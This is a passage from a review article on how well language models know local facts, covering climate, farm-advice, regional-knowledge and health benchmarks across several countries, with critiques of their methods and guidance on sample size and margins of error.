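Kuznetsov and colleagues also removed the country, region and city from the prompt, leaving only the coordinates. They report that this raised the error by an average of 27% across 13 model configurations, but the figures in their table give an average increase of only about 18%. The error rose by between 22% and 57% in six configurations and barely changed in the other seven. For GPT-5-mini, for example, it rose from 3.68 to 5.57 °C. The table has no such result for GPT-5.

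The better models generally lost the most, which suggests that they associated climates with place names more than with coordinates. An app that sends a model only a phone's coordinates may therefore get a worse answer than one that also sends the name of the nearest town.

The models did much worse on climate change. Kuznetsov and colleagues asked them how much the mean July temperature at each point had changed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C of warming, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5, but its estimates for individual points had almost no correlation with the actual warming there. Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight model, gave about 0.8 °C nearly everywhere. A model can therefore give a sensible average for the world's land but not help a farmer find out whether her district has warmed more than the next one.

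### What a July average leaves out

The test covers only July, so it measures knowledge of northern summers and southern winters. A model could do well on it and still predict January temperatures in South Africa poorly. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest extending the test to all twelve months and to rainfall. The timing of rain matters more to a bean farmer in Embu than the average temperature.

The spacing of the points also gives too much weight to the far north. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a one-degree cell at 72° north, in Greenland, has about 31% of the area of a cell at the equator, but each point counted equally in the overall scores.

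Suppose a model is 10 °C off at a point in Greenland and 2 °C off at a point on the equator. With equal weights, its root-mean-square error is √((100 + 4)/2), or about 7.2 °C. Weighting by area, which counts the Greenland point 0.31 times as much as the equatorial one, gives √((0.31 × 100 + 4)/1.31), or about 5.2 °C. GPT-5 overestimated temperatures in Greenland, so area weighting would probably reduce its overall error and its warm bias. A test meant to reflect users' experience could weight the points by population instead, and Greenland would then hardly count.

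Some of the error in the mountains may come from the questions. The prompt named the nearest city but did not give the altitude, and the ERA5 figure describes a whole grid cell. In mountainous country the nearest city is often in a valley, well below the average height of the land around it. Air typically cools by about 6.5 °C with every 1,000 m of altitude, so a correct answer for the city could look several degrees too warm for the cell. Adding the altitude to the prompt would show how much of the error this explains.

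### Farm advice for North Carolina

Studies of farm advice use questions closer to those users ask. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) built *AgriRegion*, a system that searches more than 70,000 farming documents and passes the best matches to a language model. They tested it on AgriRegion-Eval, a set of 160 questions they wrote on 12 subjects, including soil, weeds, irrigation and food safety.

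The system ranks each document by its relevance to the question and its distance from the user:

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × 1 / (1 + distance)

Distance is normalised, with 0 for a document from the user's own area. A local bulletin with a relevance of 0.7 scores 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85. It ranks higher than a more relevant document (0.9) at a distance of 1, which scores 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. Favouring nearby documents makes sense for soil and weather, which often change gradually, but legal rules change abruptly at a border. A farm in southern Virginia may be close to the area a North Carolina bulletin covers, but it still has to follow Virginia's pesticide rules.

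| System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AgriRegion | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| AgriRegion without document search | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Fanuel and colleagues report that AgriRegion's answers exactly matched the reference on 76% of the questions. That is hard to reconcile with the six sample answers they print, none of which matches its reference word for word. They also state that the system reduces hallucinations by 10–20%, but the scores above measure how much wording an answer shares with the reference, not how often it contains something false.

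The sample answers reveal little about local knowledge either. Asked for the best soil acidity for field corn in the south-eastern United States, AgriRegion and GPT-4 Turbo both gave the correct pH of 6.0 to 6.5. AgriRegion added only that this includes North Carolina. The study covers only that state, so it can't show whether the system would change its advice for a farm in Ghana, or even Arizona. The models it was compared with were also old when the paper appeared.

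### Agronomists' answers for Kenya and Bihar

Collis and colleagues report on the AIEP Initiative, which the Gates Foundation funded to build five farm advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Agronomists from the two countries helped write its "Golden Q&A", a set of 114 questions with reference answers in English. The agronomists chose some of the questions themselves, and others came from 28,896 questions users had sent to the services. The initiative has not published the set, to keep it out of future models' training data.

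The agronomists then rated several models' answers for factual correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and how easily a farmer could act on them. They gave all the models high ratings, with no statistically significant differences between them. The models may all have been good, the questions may have been too easy, or 114 questions may have been too few to reveal a difference. An LLM judge's average ratings were similar or slightly lower, but its ratings of individual answers had only a low to medium correlation with the agronomists'.

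Collis and colleagues found it hard to write demanding questions with a single correct answer. The right amount of fertiliser depends on what the farmer grew before, how much she has already applied and what she can afford. In a separate survey of more than 800 farmers, half of those who had not followed the advice said it was because they lacked money or supplies. A reference answer can therefore be agronomically correct and still recommend something a farmer can't buy.

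An English test also misses errors that occur before the question reaches the model. In one case, a speech recognition program mistranscribed the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom", which was then translated into English as "mosquitoes". Translation programs also mistake some spellings of the Hindi word for rice in the field for the word for money. Errors like these prevent a model from answering a question it would otherwise have answered perfectly.

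Digital Green, a non-profit that took part in AIEP, has built a much larger set for Bihar. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) describe 11,966 questions with answers that local experts corrected or approved in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*. The experts' work in several countries showed which advice can be reused elsewhere. The proportions of nutrients a crop needs are much the same everywhere, but advice on rice pests differs between Bihar and western Kenya because the two places have different pests and pesticide rules.

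The Digital Green team split each expert answer into separate facts, about nine on average. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that appear in the model's answer, and precision is the share of the model's facts that appear in the expert's. If the expert gives nine facts and the model gives four, three of which match the expert's, recall is 33% and precision is 75%.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
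|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, after training on the expert answers | 50.3% | 53.3% |

Correct advice can still score low on recall. Llama 3 8B gave very short answers, which were nearly always right but left out most of what the experts included. A true fact can also lower precision if the expert's answer doesn't mention it. The extra training probably taught GPT-4o Mini both new facts about Bihar and what these experts tend to mention.

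Contradictions are better evidence of harmful advice. In 200 questions about pesticides, the untrained models contradicted the experts about six times and the trained models about three times. The difference is too small to rule out chance. A second model had also rewritten the trained models' answers for farmers. All the models tested are now well behind the best.

### Registered pesticides in Ghana

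A pesticide that is legal in the United States may not be registered in Ghana, so a model can recommend an effective product that a Ghanaian farmer cannot legally use. Pezego-HITL, the Ghanaian system mentioned earlier, looks up products in a database of registered pesticides, then checks the draft advice against the rules on ingredients, doses and the crop's stage of growth. If a new case closely resembles an earlier one, the system reuses advice that an agricultural officer has already approved.

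Li and colleagues tested it on 1,240 simulated pest reports from Ghana's Eastern and Ashanti regions. A reply counted as compliant only if it met every rule. GPT-5.5 Pro judged the replies.

| Set-up | Compliant with GPT-5.4-nano | Compliant with a small open-weight Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 44% |
| With a search of general documents | 71% | 53% |
| With a search of the pesticide database | 83% | 68% |
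| With automatic criticism and correction | 89% | 79% |
| Full system | 94% | 86% |

Both models improved most when their source changed from general documents to the database. A text search can find a passage about an insecticide without establishing whether Ghana allows it on maize at a particular stage of growth, but a database can store that rule. The effect of the final step is harder to interpret because the full system reused earlier advice in 59.6% of cases. Its 94% result partly reflects how often the simulated reports resembled earlier ones, and real reports may be more varied.

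The overall rate also doesn't show why a reply failed. Working alone, GPT-5.4-nano broke at least one rule in 38% of cases, but a failure could mean an unregistered product, a wrong dose or the wrong growth stage. Only an unregistered product would suggest that the model was recommending another country's products.

To check the judge, Li and colleagues used 135 drafts that Ghanaian agricultural officers had reviewed during training workshops. The officers accepted 116 and made substantial changes to 19. The judge flagged 16 of those 19, along with two that the officers had accepted. It therefore agreed with the officers on 130 of the 135, or 96%, although the paper gives its accuracy as 91.9%.

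Both figures are high, but the officers and the judge were assessing slightly different things. Of the 19 drafts the officers changed, 16 needed changes to the choice or dose of pesticide. In some of these, the officers added the names of brands sold locally or an exact dilution, such as 30 to 40 ml per knapsack sprayer. A draft without these details may comply with every rule and still leave the farmer unsure what to buy or how much to mix.

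## Geography within countries: US counties and French regions

A maize farmer in Ghana's Ashanti region needs facts about a district, but many tests of models' geographical knowledge compare only whole countries. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, in about 200 countries. They measured how far each answer was from the true figure:

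relative error = difference between the answer and the true figure ÷ the larger of the two

If a country has 10 million people and a model answers 8 million, the error is 0.2. The average error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times as high.

Part of that gap may come from the statistics themselves. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that always answers 100% will be right about Canada and badly wrong about Chad. Small mistakes also produce large relative errors when the true figure is small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the relative error is 0.5.

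Moayeri and colleagues suspected that the models had seen less text about poorer countries, but they left the cause open because the World Bank publishes these figures for every country and the models had probably seen them in training. With web search, which they tried on only one model, the average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups almost disappeared.

Newer tests still find differences between continents. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of lists of facts from Wikipedia, reports that models do worst on Africa and Asia and best on the Americas and Europe. These differences barely affect its overall score, because 78% of the questions concern North America. South America's good result is surprising, since *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material made up less than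 0.2% on average.

### American counties

If English-language sources were the whole problem, models should know small American places well. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, wrote 14,782 questions about 526 counties, the districts that make up most American states. They drew on three kinds of source:

- official statistics, mainly from the census, with 34 figures for each of 180 counties, split equally between urban, suburban and rural ones (6,120 questions)
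- local news from 2020 and 2021 (4,662 questions)
- local Reddit forums from January 2024 to March 2025 (4,000 questions).

Half of the statistical questions require a number, such as a county's median household income, and half require a comparison of two counties. OpenAI's o3 wrote the news and forum questions. Gao and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier, in Montana's Glacier National Park. The answer, 2005, comes from a report they assign to Missoula County, although the park is in other counties further north and few people in Missoula would know the date.

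The table shows the two models that Gao and colleagues tested with and without web search. Both date from 2025.

| Model | Non-numerical, no search | Non-numerical, with search | Numerical, no search | Numerical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

The highest scores in the study were 56.8% on the non-numerical (or "narrative") questions and 15.5% on the numerical ones. The 56.8% figure probably includes the comparisons between counties, some of which a model could get right by guessing "higher" or "lower".

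The numerical score is low partly because an answer had to be within 2% of the true figure. If a county's median household income is $60,000, a model that answers $62,000 gets no credit, even though its answer is close. The 15.5% score therefore measures nearly exact recall, which most residents don't have either.

Web search had mixed effects. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but they compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's own score by 4.3 points. GPT-4.1 with search did better on numerical questions but lost 11.4 points on the others. It declined to answer 7.1% of those other questions, which could explain much but not all of the loss.

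Larger models didn't always do better. Qwen3-235B scored 27.3% on the non-numerical questions, slightly below Qwen3-14B's 27.5%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the problem is the design of current models rather than simple gaps in their knowledge, but they ran no experiment that separates these explanations. A fact that appeared once in a county newspaper would be hard for a model of any design to learn.

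### French regions

France is a useful comparison because there is plenty of French text online. In *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French about the 13 regions of metropolitan France, the part of the country in Europe. The questions cover 12 subjects, including history, farming, transport and language, and 141 of them are about the country as a whole.

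Gemini 3 Flash drafted the questions from French documents. Each has one correct answer, three wrong ones and "I don't know", which counts as wrong. The researchers told Gemini to take the wrong options from other French or European regions, so that a model couldn't answer correctly just by recognising something as French. One question asks which territory, annexed in 1768, kept using Italian in notaries' records until the mid-19th century. The options are Savoy, the County of Nice, Lorraine and Corsica. Savoy and Nice also have historical ties to Italy, so the model needs the date to identify Corsica.

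Two volunteers checked a quarter of the 4,354 draft questions and judged 7.2% of those incorrect. Claude Opus 5 screened the rest. The volunteers then reviewed 190 questions that more than 90% of the open-weight models had answered incorrectly, and removed 41. Some of the questions that no person checked may still have wrong gold answers.

Luciole-23B, trained mainly on French, scored highest of the 32 open-weight models, averaging 75.6%. Three larger models, which the researchers used through online services, did much better: GLM-5.3 scored 85.4%, GLM-5.3-Flash 86.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.2%. Gemini may have benefited from questions that an earlier Gemini model wrote, but this doesn't explain the high scores of the two GLM models, which come from a Chinese company.

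Accuracy also rose with size among the open-weight models, which had between 1 and 30 billion parameters, by about 28 points for each tenfold increase. This suggests that larger models can learn more about small places, although recognising the right option is easier than producing a county's unemployment rate.

The open-weight models' average accuracy ranged from 51.7% for Centre-Val de Loire to 63.5% for Île-de-France, the region around Paris. Population doesn't explain the order. Corsica, the least populated of the 13 regions, came second with 60.2%, while Occitanie, with about six million people, came second to last with 51.9%.

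Models may do well on Corsica because it is an island with its own language and an unusual history, and people have written a great deal about it. Its questions may also be easier, since only one of the 107 is about demography, one of the hardest subjects, compared with 21 of the 137 for Centre-Val de Loire. The 12-point gap between the best-known and least-known regions therefore partly reflects which questions the researchers happened to have for each.

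Almeida Carneiro and colleagues also separately analyzed 220 questions about regional varieties of French. Models trained mainly on French had no consistent advantage over multilingual models of the same size. The researchers suggest that regional French is as scarce in French training text as in multilingual text. If so, adding more general French text won't necessarily teach a model how people speak in Occitanie.

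### Everyday life in five parts of India

A question about everyday customs may have no single correct answer, even if it names the country. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) introduced INDICA, a benchmark of everyday practices in North, South, East, West and Central India. Five people from each region answered 611 questions, and a region's answer counted only if at least four of the five agreed.

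Of the 515 questions that had an agreed answer in at least one of India's five regions, 132 had one in all five. The regions gave the same answer to 52 of those 132, or 39.4%. The usual gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery with sweets in Central India.

This share depends heavily on how strictly the researchers defined agreement, as they counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive fabrics. With only five participants per region, one person's answer could determine whether a region counted as agreeing. The participants used an online research platform, so they may not represent poorer or rural Indians. But some differences are clearly real. Shops in the East offer most of their discounts around the festival of Durga Puja, while those in the North do so around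 Diwali.

Madhusudan and colleagues then asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about each region by name. Only 13.4% to 20.9% of the replies were fully correct. With half credit for partly correct replies, the models scored about 50%.

The low figure reflects long replies more than missing knowledge. In a sample of 100 partly correct replies from Claude, 89 contained the right idea but added too much. For instance, when asked which colours people in West India avoid, models gave the expected answer, black on auspicious holidays, but added mourning periods and particular weekdays. Those additions may be true, since five people's short answers can't cover every custom in a region. Between 10.6% and 17.8% of the replies were simply wrong.

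In a second test, the researchers left the region out of 79 questions that had at least three different regional answers, and offered those answers as options. If the models had no preference, they would choose each region's answer about 20% of the time.

| Region | Share of choices, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8% |
| North | 22.4–26.1% |
| South | 16.6–19.9% |
| East | 13.3–18.9% |
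| West | 12.9–17.7% |

All eight models favoured Central and North India. The researchers asked each model each question 30 times, but repeated replies to one question aren't independent. Their significance tests therefore overstate the strength of the evidence, which comes from only 79 questions.

Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the preference partly to Hindi, which is spoken mainly in the North and Centre and has far more text online than languages such as Odia or Kannada. They also mention Bollywood, the Hindi film industry, which they place in the same two regions. But Bollywood is based in Mumbai, on the west coast, and the models chose West India's answers least often. The amount of Hindi text online is a more plausible explanation, but the study didn't test it.

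### Why African cities came out ahead

Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) found the opposite of the usual pattern in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, which tested eight open-weight models on time differences between 289 places in 217 countries. In one question, the time in Zagreb is 5:24 pm on 14 September 2023, and the model has to give the time in Managua, Nicaragua. The correct answer is 9:24 am, but Llama 3 70B answered 11:24 am.

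Llama 3 70B was the most accurate of the eight models. It answered 56.1% of these questions correctly, and 33.4% when it also had to add some hours. It did best on African cities and much worse on North American ones.

The test measures calculation as much as geography. Llama 3 70B gave the correct time zone for 90% of the places when asked for it directly, but often failed to use that information in the harder questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose to 76.3% when the researchers included both time zones.

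Clock changes probably explain some of Africa's advantage. Most African countries keep the same time all year, so a model that has learned one time difference from Greenwich for Lagos will be right in any month. For Chicago, it has to learn two and know when each applies. In a sample of 200 wrong answers to the harder questions, about a quarter involved a mistake with daylight saving time.

The choice of places may matter too. Holtermann and colleagues took them from a database that records the history of local time. Its African entries are mostly capitals and other large cities, such as Lagos and Johannesburg, while its North American entries include Nome, in Alaska, and Atikokan, a small town in Ontario. A model may well have read more about Lagos than about Atikokan, even though Atikokan is in a rich, English-speaking country.

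Holtermann and colleagues didn't test either explanation for the African result, but they checked whether familiar names helped. They measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on the sentence "I live in" followed by the city and country. Llama 3 70B answered 53.9% of the questions correctly when both places had fairly low perplexity, and 29.9% when both were in the highest quarter. Perplexity is a rough guide to familiarity, because an unusual spelling can also raise it, but it predicted accuracy better than continent, national income or population.

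### English sources or too little text

If the main problem is that models learn from English-language sources, they should know American places well, and training them on more text in other languages should help elsewhere. If the main problem is that people write little about small places, models should struggle with those places in every country, including the United States.

The county results support the second explanation, because these are American places and the questions come from English sources. But Gao and colleagues didn't ask the same questions about counties in Kenya or departments in France. Models might do much worse there, because less is written about those places and less of it is in English. The results show that models can do badly on small places even when the sources are in English, but they don't rule out an effect of language.

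Comparing countries that share a language separates the two explanations better. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on local vocabulary, and they generally did best on words from Spain. On yes-or-no questions, the scores mainly followed the amount of digital text from each country, as the scarcity explanation predicts. On multiple-choice questions, they mainly followed how similar a country's vocabulary was to Spain's. With only 21 countries, neither result is firm, but English sources can't easily explain either.

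The total amount of text about a place is probably too crude a measure. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that models recall facts better when the topic is more frequent. This may explain the puzzle in WorldBench, where the figures were public for every country. Newspapers repeat the American unemployment rate every month, while Burundi's may appear in only a few tables, so a model could have seen both in training but recall only the American one.

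Repetition could also explain why models do better on Corsica than on Occitanie, and why they do well on questions about South America taken from Wikipedia despite the continent's tiny share of training datasets. Neither study counted how often the facts appeared, so this is a guess. Scarcity could also explain why most models miss some exam questions from Ghana in both English and the original language, but so could faulty translations.

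The two explanations call for different remedies. If a town's rules are online in French or Twi, a developer can add that text to the training data. If they aren't online, neither more training nor a web search will help, and someone has to get them from the town hall. Researchers could find out which problem is more common by asking the same questions about towns of similar size in the United States, France and Ghana, and counting how often each answer appears online in English and in the local language.

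## How a test for one place is built

Someone who has collected a town's rules still has to turn them into questions, decide which answers to accept and keep those answers up to date. Two recent projects deal with different parts of this work. LatamBoard is a website where organisations can publish and run Latin American benchmarks. Samiksha, an evaluation of health chatbots in India, began by asking local organisations what people want to know.

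### LatamBoard

In July, Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) presented LatamBoard as a shared site for tests from universities, public bodies, professional groups and companies in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*. Each benchmark gets an address made up of a task, a domain and a language. For example, /extract/medical/es-CL is for extracting information from medical text in Chilean Spanish. The task comes first because every exam tests a particular skill, and the domain comes second because a correct answer in medicine differs from one in law or finance.

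Locale codes don't always identify a place precisely enough. The code "es-MX" means Mexican Spanish, but Mexican tenancy law varies by state. The codes also have no field for the date on which the answers were correct, so a legal benchmark would need to record the state and the date elsewhere.

Every benchmark on the site must have an open licence, and others must be able to run it from start to finish and reproduce the result. A standard protocol is supposed to make scores comparable between systems. The system tested can be a single model or a complete product, such as a chatbot that searches legal documents before it answers. The questions, reference answers and scoring stay the same in either case.

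Daniel and colleagues mention "the first regional benchmarks" on the site but don't say how many there are or report any results, so LatamBoard is still more of a plan than a source of evidence. Their claim that Latin America lacks a "benchmark layer" needs some qualification. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a ranking for varieties of Spanish and the languages of Spain and Latin America. *Local Knowledge at a Price* describes CHOCLO, the Chilean centre CENIA's set of 104,847 questions on the region's food, wildlife, geography and traditions. LatamBoard would add a common place for tests of practical work, such as finding medical terms in Mexican health records.

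LatamBoard's founders want public bodies to use the benchmarks to audit AI systems, and companies to use them to improve those systems. A company would have a program try many versions of its instructions to a model and keep those that raise the score. SURUS, the company behind LatamBoard, lists this technique, called automatic prompt optimisation, among the things it builds, so it has a commercial interest in companies using the benchmarks this way.

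If a company tunes its chatbot on the 200 questions that a ministry later uses to check it, the score will overstate how well the chatbot answers new questions. Daniel and colleagues acknowledge that models may also learn published questions during training, but do not resolve this problem. Companies could tune on a public set while the ministry keeps a separate set for audits.

### Health questions from Indian users

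To build the Samiksha benchmark, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2026) interviewed five Indian health organisations between June and August 2025, four of which had already deployed chatbots. They sorted the topics raised into eight themes, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, and added a category for everything else.

Fifteen paid data workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 questions in their own languages. One question was whether papaya leaves help with dengue. In another, the writer explained that older women at home want babies breastfed straight after birth but hospital doctors prevent it, and asked what to do.

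An exam question can test whether a model can state when breastfeeding should start, but not whether it can help a mother whose family and hospital disagree about it. The World Health Organization recommends starting within an hour of birth, so a model that simply repeats the doctors' advice could mislead her if they tell her to wait longer.

Hamna and colleagues had 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judge replies from Sarvam-M (an Indian model), Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The speakers rated each reply's clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness, compared replies in pairs, and recorded their reasons as voice notes. The researchers wrote no gold answers because medical experts would have needed a lot of time to produce them and many of the questions have several reasonable answers.

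The human raters preferred Qwen3 overall and liked Llama least. They marked replies down for missing information, subtle factual errors and weak use of the local language. Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, often missed these problems and gave nearly every reply close to full marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human ratings.

Some of that disagreement may come from noise in the human ratings. Hamna and colleagues treat the wider spread of human scores as a sign of finer judgement, but inconsistent raters would also produce a wide spread. Knowing how often two people gave the same reply the same rating would help to distinguish these explanations. The raters found accuracy hard to judge, and the researchers now recommend a separate set of criteria for experts. The researchers also didn't run a general medical benchmark on the three models,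 so their study can't show how much the ranking would have changed on one.

### From a decision to a gold answer

A local test should start with the people who will rely on it and the decision they have to make. In their documentation audit, Nayeem and Rafiei found that benchmark makers often mention their intended users but don't use that information to design the test. Yet different users need different answers. The Indian organisations reported that community health workers preferred short replies, while patients and carers wanted longer, more reassuring ones.

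Suppose a tenants' advice service in Nairobi wants a model to draft replies that its staff will check. The questions tenants have already sent it, with personal details removed, are a better starting point for a test than a law exam of the kind used in INCLUDE-2.0, because tenants and examiners ask about different things. But real questions often make little sense outside the conversation they came from. Samiksha's data workers translated 260 questions from a health chatbot's logs into each language, and the researchers left all of them out of the evaluation. One was "how to take the shadow pill", in which "shadow" was probably a literal translation of Chhaya, the Hindi name of an Indian contraceptive.

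Hamna and colleagues now plan to have local writers expand such questions and add the missing context. Questions that writers invented from scratch tended to be less urgent than real ones, and the examples given to writers influenced what they wrote. Several wrote about rat bites after seeing a question about snakebites.

Each gold answer needs a record that another person can check. The new Japanese speed limit mentioned earlier could have an entry like this:

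| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the speed limit on a residential road with no centre line or speed sign? |
| Place | Japan |
| Gold answer | 30 km/h |
| Legal source | Order for Enforcement of the Road Traffic Act |
| In force from | 1 September 2026 |
| Previous answer | 60 km/h |
| Other accepted forms | 30 kph; 30 kilometres an hour |
| Next check | 1 September 2027, or when the order changes |

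The previous answer helps explain mistakes. A model that replies "60" has probably learned the old rule, while one that replies "25 mph" may be applying an American limit.

A local expert should then answer the question without seeing the gold answer. If the two answers differ, either the gold answer is wrong or the question is unclear. Daniel and colleagues point out that making a benchmark requires subject knowledge, programming, statistics and software maintenance, and that one person rarely has all these skills. They conclude that no amount of money will produce enough tests until experts can write them without technical help. But a team can combine these skills, as the architects, fire engineer and researchers did for Hong Kong's fire code. Samiksha's interviews took only a few hours of each organisation's time, but the organisations were unpaid and could not have done much more.

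The marking rule has to accept the ways local people write amounts and dates. In Kenya, "KSh 10,000", "KES 10,000" and "10,000 shillings" are the same amount, and 3/4/2026 means 3 April. A marking program should convert replies to one standard form before comparing them with the correct answer. The test can also include questions that name no country, or pairs of questions with different answers for Kenya and the United States, to check whether the model answers for the right country.

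Finally, the makers need to decide which questions to publish. ODESIA, a Spanish leaderboard, keeps the test data for its core tasks private and adds a second set of tasks with public data. A local test could likewise publish enough questions for outsiders to judge their quality and keep the rest private. The test should also have a date for its next full revision and a named person or organisation responsible for it.

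### How many questions are enough

Multiplying the standard error used earlier for the MMLU scores by 1.96 gives a score's 95% margin of error:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 questions (n) and 70% accuracy (p), the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 6.4 percentage points. The model's accuracy on similar questions could therefore plausibly be from 63.6% to 76.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

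| Questions | Margin at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points |
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 200 | ±6.4 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points |

Suppose that model A answers 140 of the 200 questions correctly (70%) and model B answers 148 (74%). If they had answered different sets of questions, the margin of error on B's 4-point lead would be 8.8 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question when they take the same test, because the same questions are usually hard for both. If B got 18 questions right that A got wrong, and A got 10 right that B got wrong, the margin falls to 5.2 points. That is still larger than B's lead, so the lead could be due to chance.

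A test needs many questions to reliably detect a small difference between two models. In one of Miller's examples, it takes 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. In another example, a test has 198 questions and the models' answers vary between attempts. It can reliably detect differences of 13.2 points or more if each question is asked once, and 7.5 points or more if each is asked ten times. Further repeats would help less and less, because they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

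*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested random samples of 500 questions from MMLU-Pro. When two models differed by 2 points, the sample more than 90% of the time ranked them in the same order as the much larger set it came from. This result looks more encouraging than Miller's calculation, which sets a stricter standard because the difference has to be large enough to rule out chance.

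These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same tenancy act are not, because a model that has never learned the act will probably miss most of them. For DROP, which has many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error. In a test with ten questions on each of 20 acts, a correlation of 0.2 between answers about the same act would raise the margin of error from 6.4 to about 10.6 points. Covering more acts with fewer questions on each would reduce it.

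The usual formula also works badly for very small sets. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here gives a range of 84% to 100%. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate margins and paired comparisons from a test's results.

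A test with 200 questions can still be enough for some decisions. If the advice service in Nairobi requires 90% accuracy and a model scores 70%, the margin of error doesn't affect the decision. The service needs more questions only if it has to choose between two models with similar scores.

### With or without web search

Many chatbots can look up a rule they haven't learned, so a test without search may underestimate the accuracy of the answers users get. But search can introduce errors. In the studies described earlier, it lowered GPT-4.1's score on non-numerical questions about American counties and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to present American rules as universal.

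*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examined which sources models find. The study, from November, compared Google, Bing and Yahoo with four models that are now old (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar). The researchers collected 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine countries and turned each into a question. They asked each question in English and the local language, with the user's location set to either the United States or the country concerned.

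For a user in the country who asked in the local language, an average of 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic. The models' shares were lower:

| Model | Difference from the average search engine |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 points |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 points |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 points |

The pattern changed with the user's language and location. When someone in the country asked in English, GPT-4o mini returned a domestic share 5.9 points higher than the search engines did. A local test with web search should therefore set both the language and the location to match its users.

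The 41.3% is less reliable than the differences between systems. One example question, listed under Mexico, is about weekend events in the Quad Cities, which are in Iowa and Illinois. Mexican newspapers would have little reason to cover those events. Such questions lower the domestic share for every system, so they affect comparisons between systems less.

Kerche and colleagues measured where the sources came from, not whether the answers were correct. A foreign news agency can report a Peruvian law more accurately than a Peruvian newspaper does. They cite an earlier experiment in which Google search made Gemini slightly more accurate on questions about local culture but also more likely to choose stereotypical answers.

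It makes sense to run a local test without search, to measure what the model has learned, and again with search, to get closer to what users will experience. Saving the pages the model found would show whether a wrong answer came from a foreign source or from misreading a local one. It would also help to meet LatamBoard's requirement for repeatable runs, because live search results change. Private questions are particularly useful in the runs with search, since the model might otherwise find the published answer key.

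### Objections to local tests

Expert work can be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed. Samiksha paid its data workers 10 rupees per question, so its 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, or less than $100. It also paid 20 rupees per rating task, which would have added about $1,100 if one person had rated each reply and made each comparison once. These sums leave out training, coordination and the researchers' salaries, and they don't cover expert answers. But a test of one area of law doesn't need to be as large as CUAD. *Our experience running independent evaluations on LLMs* argues that small groups with modest budgets can produce useful tests if they keep them simple and publish their settings. Several advice services could also share one test.

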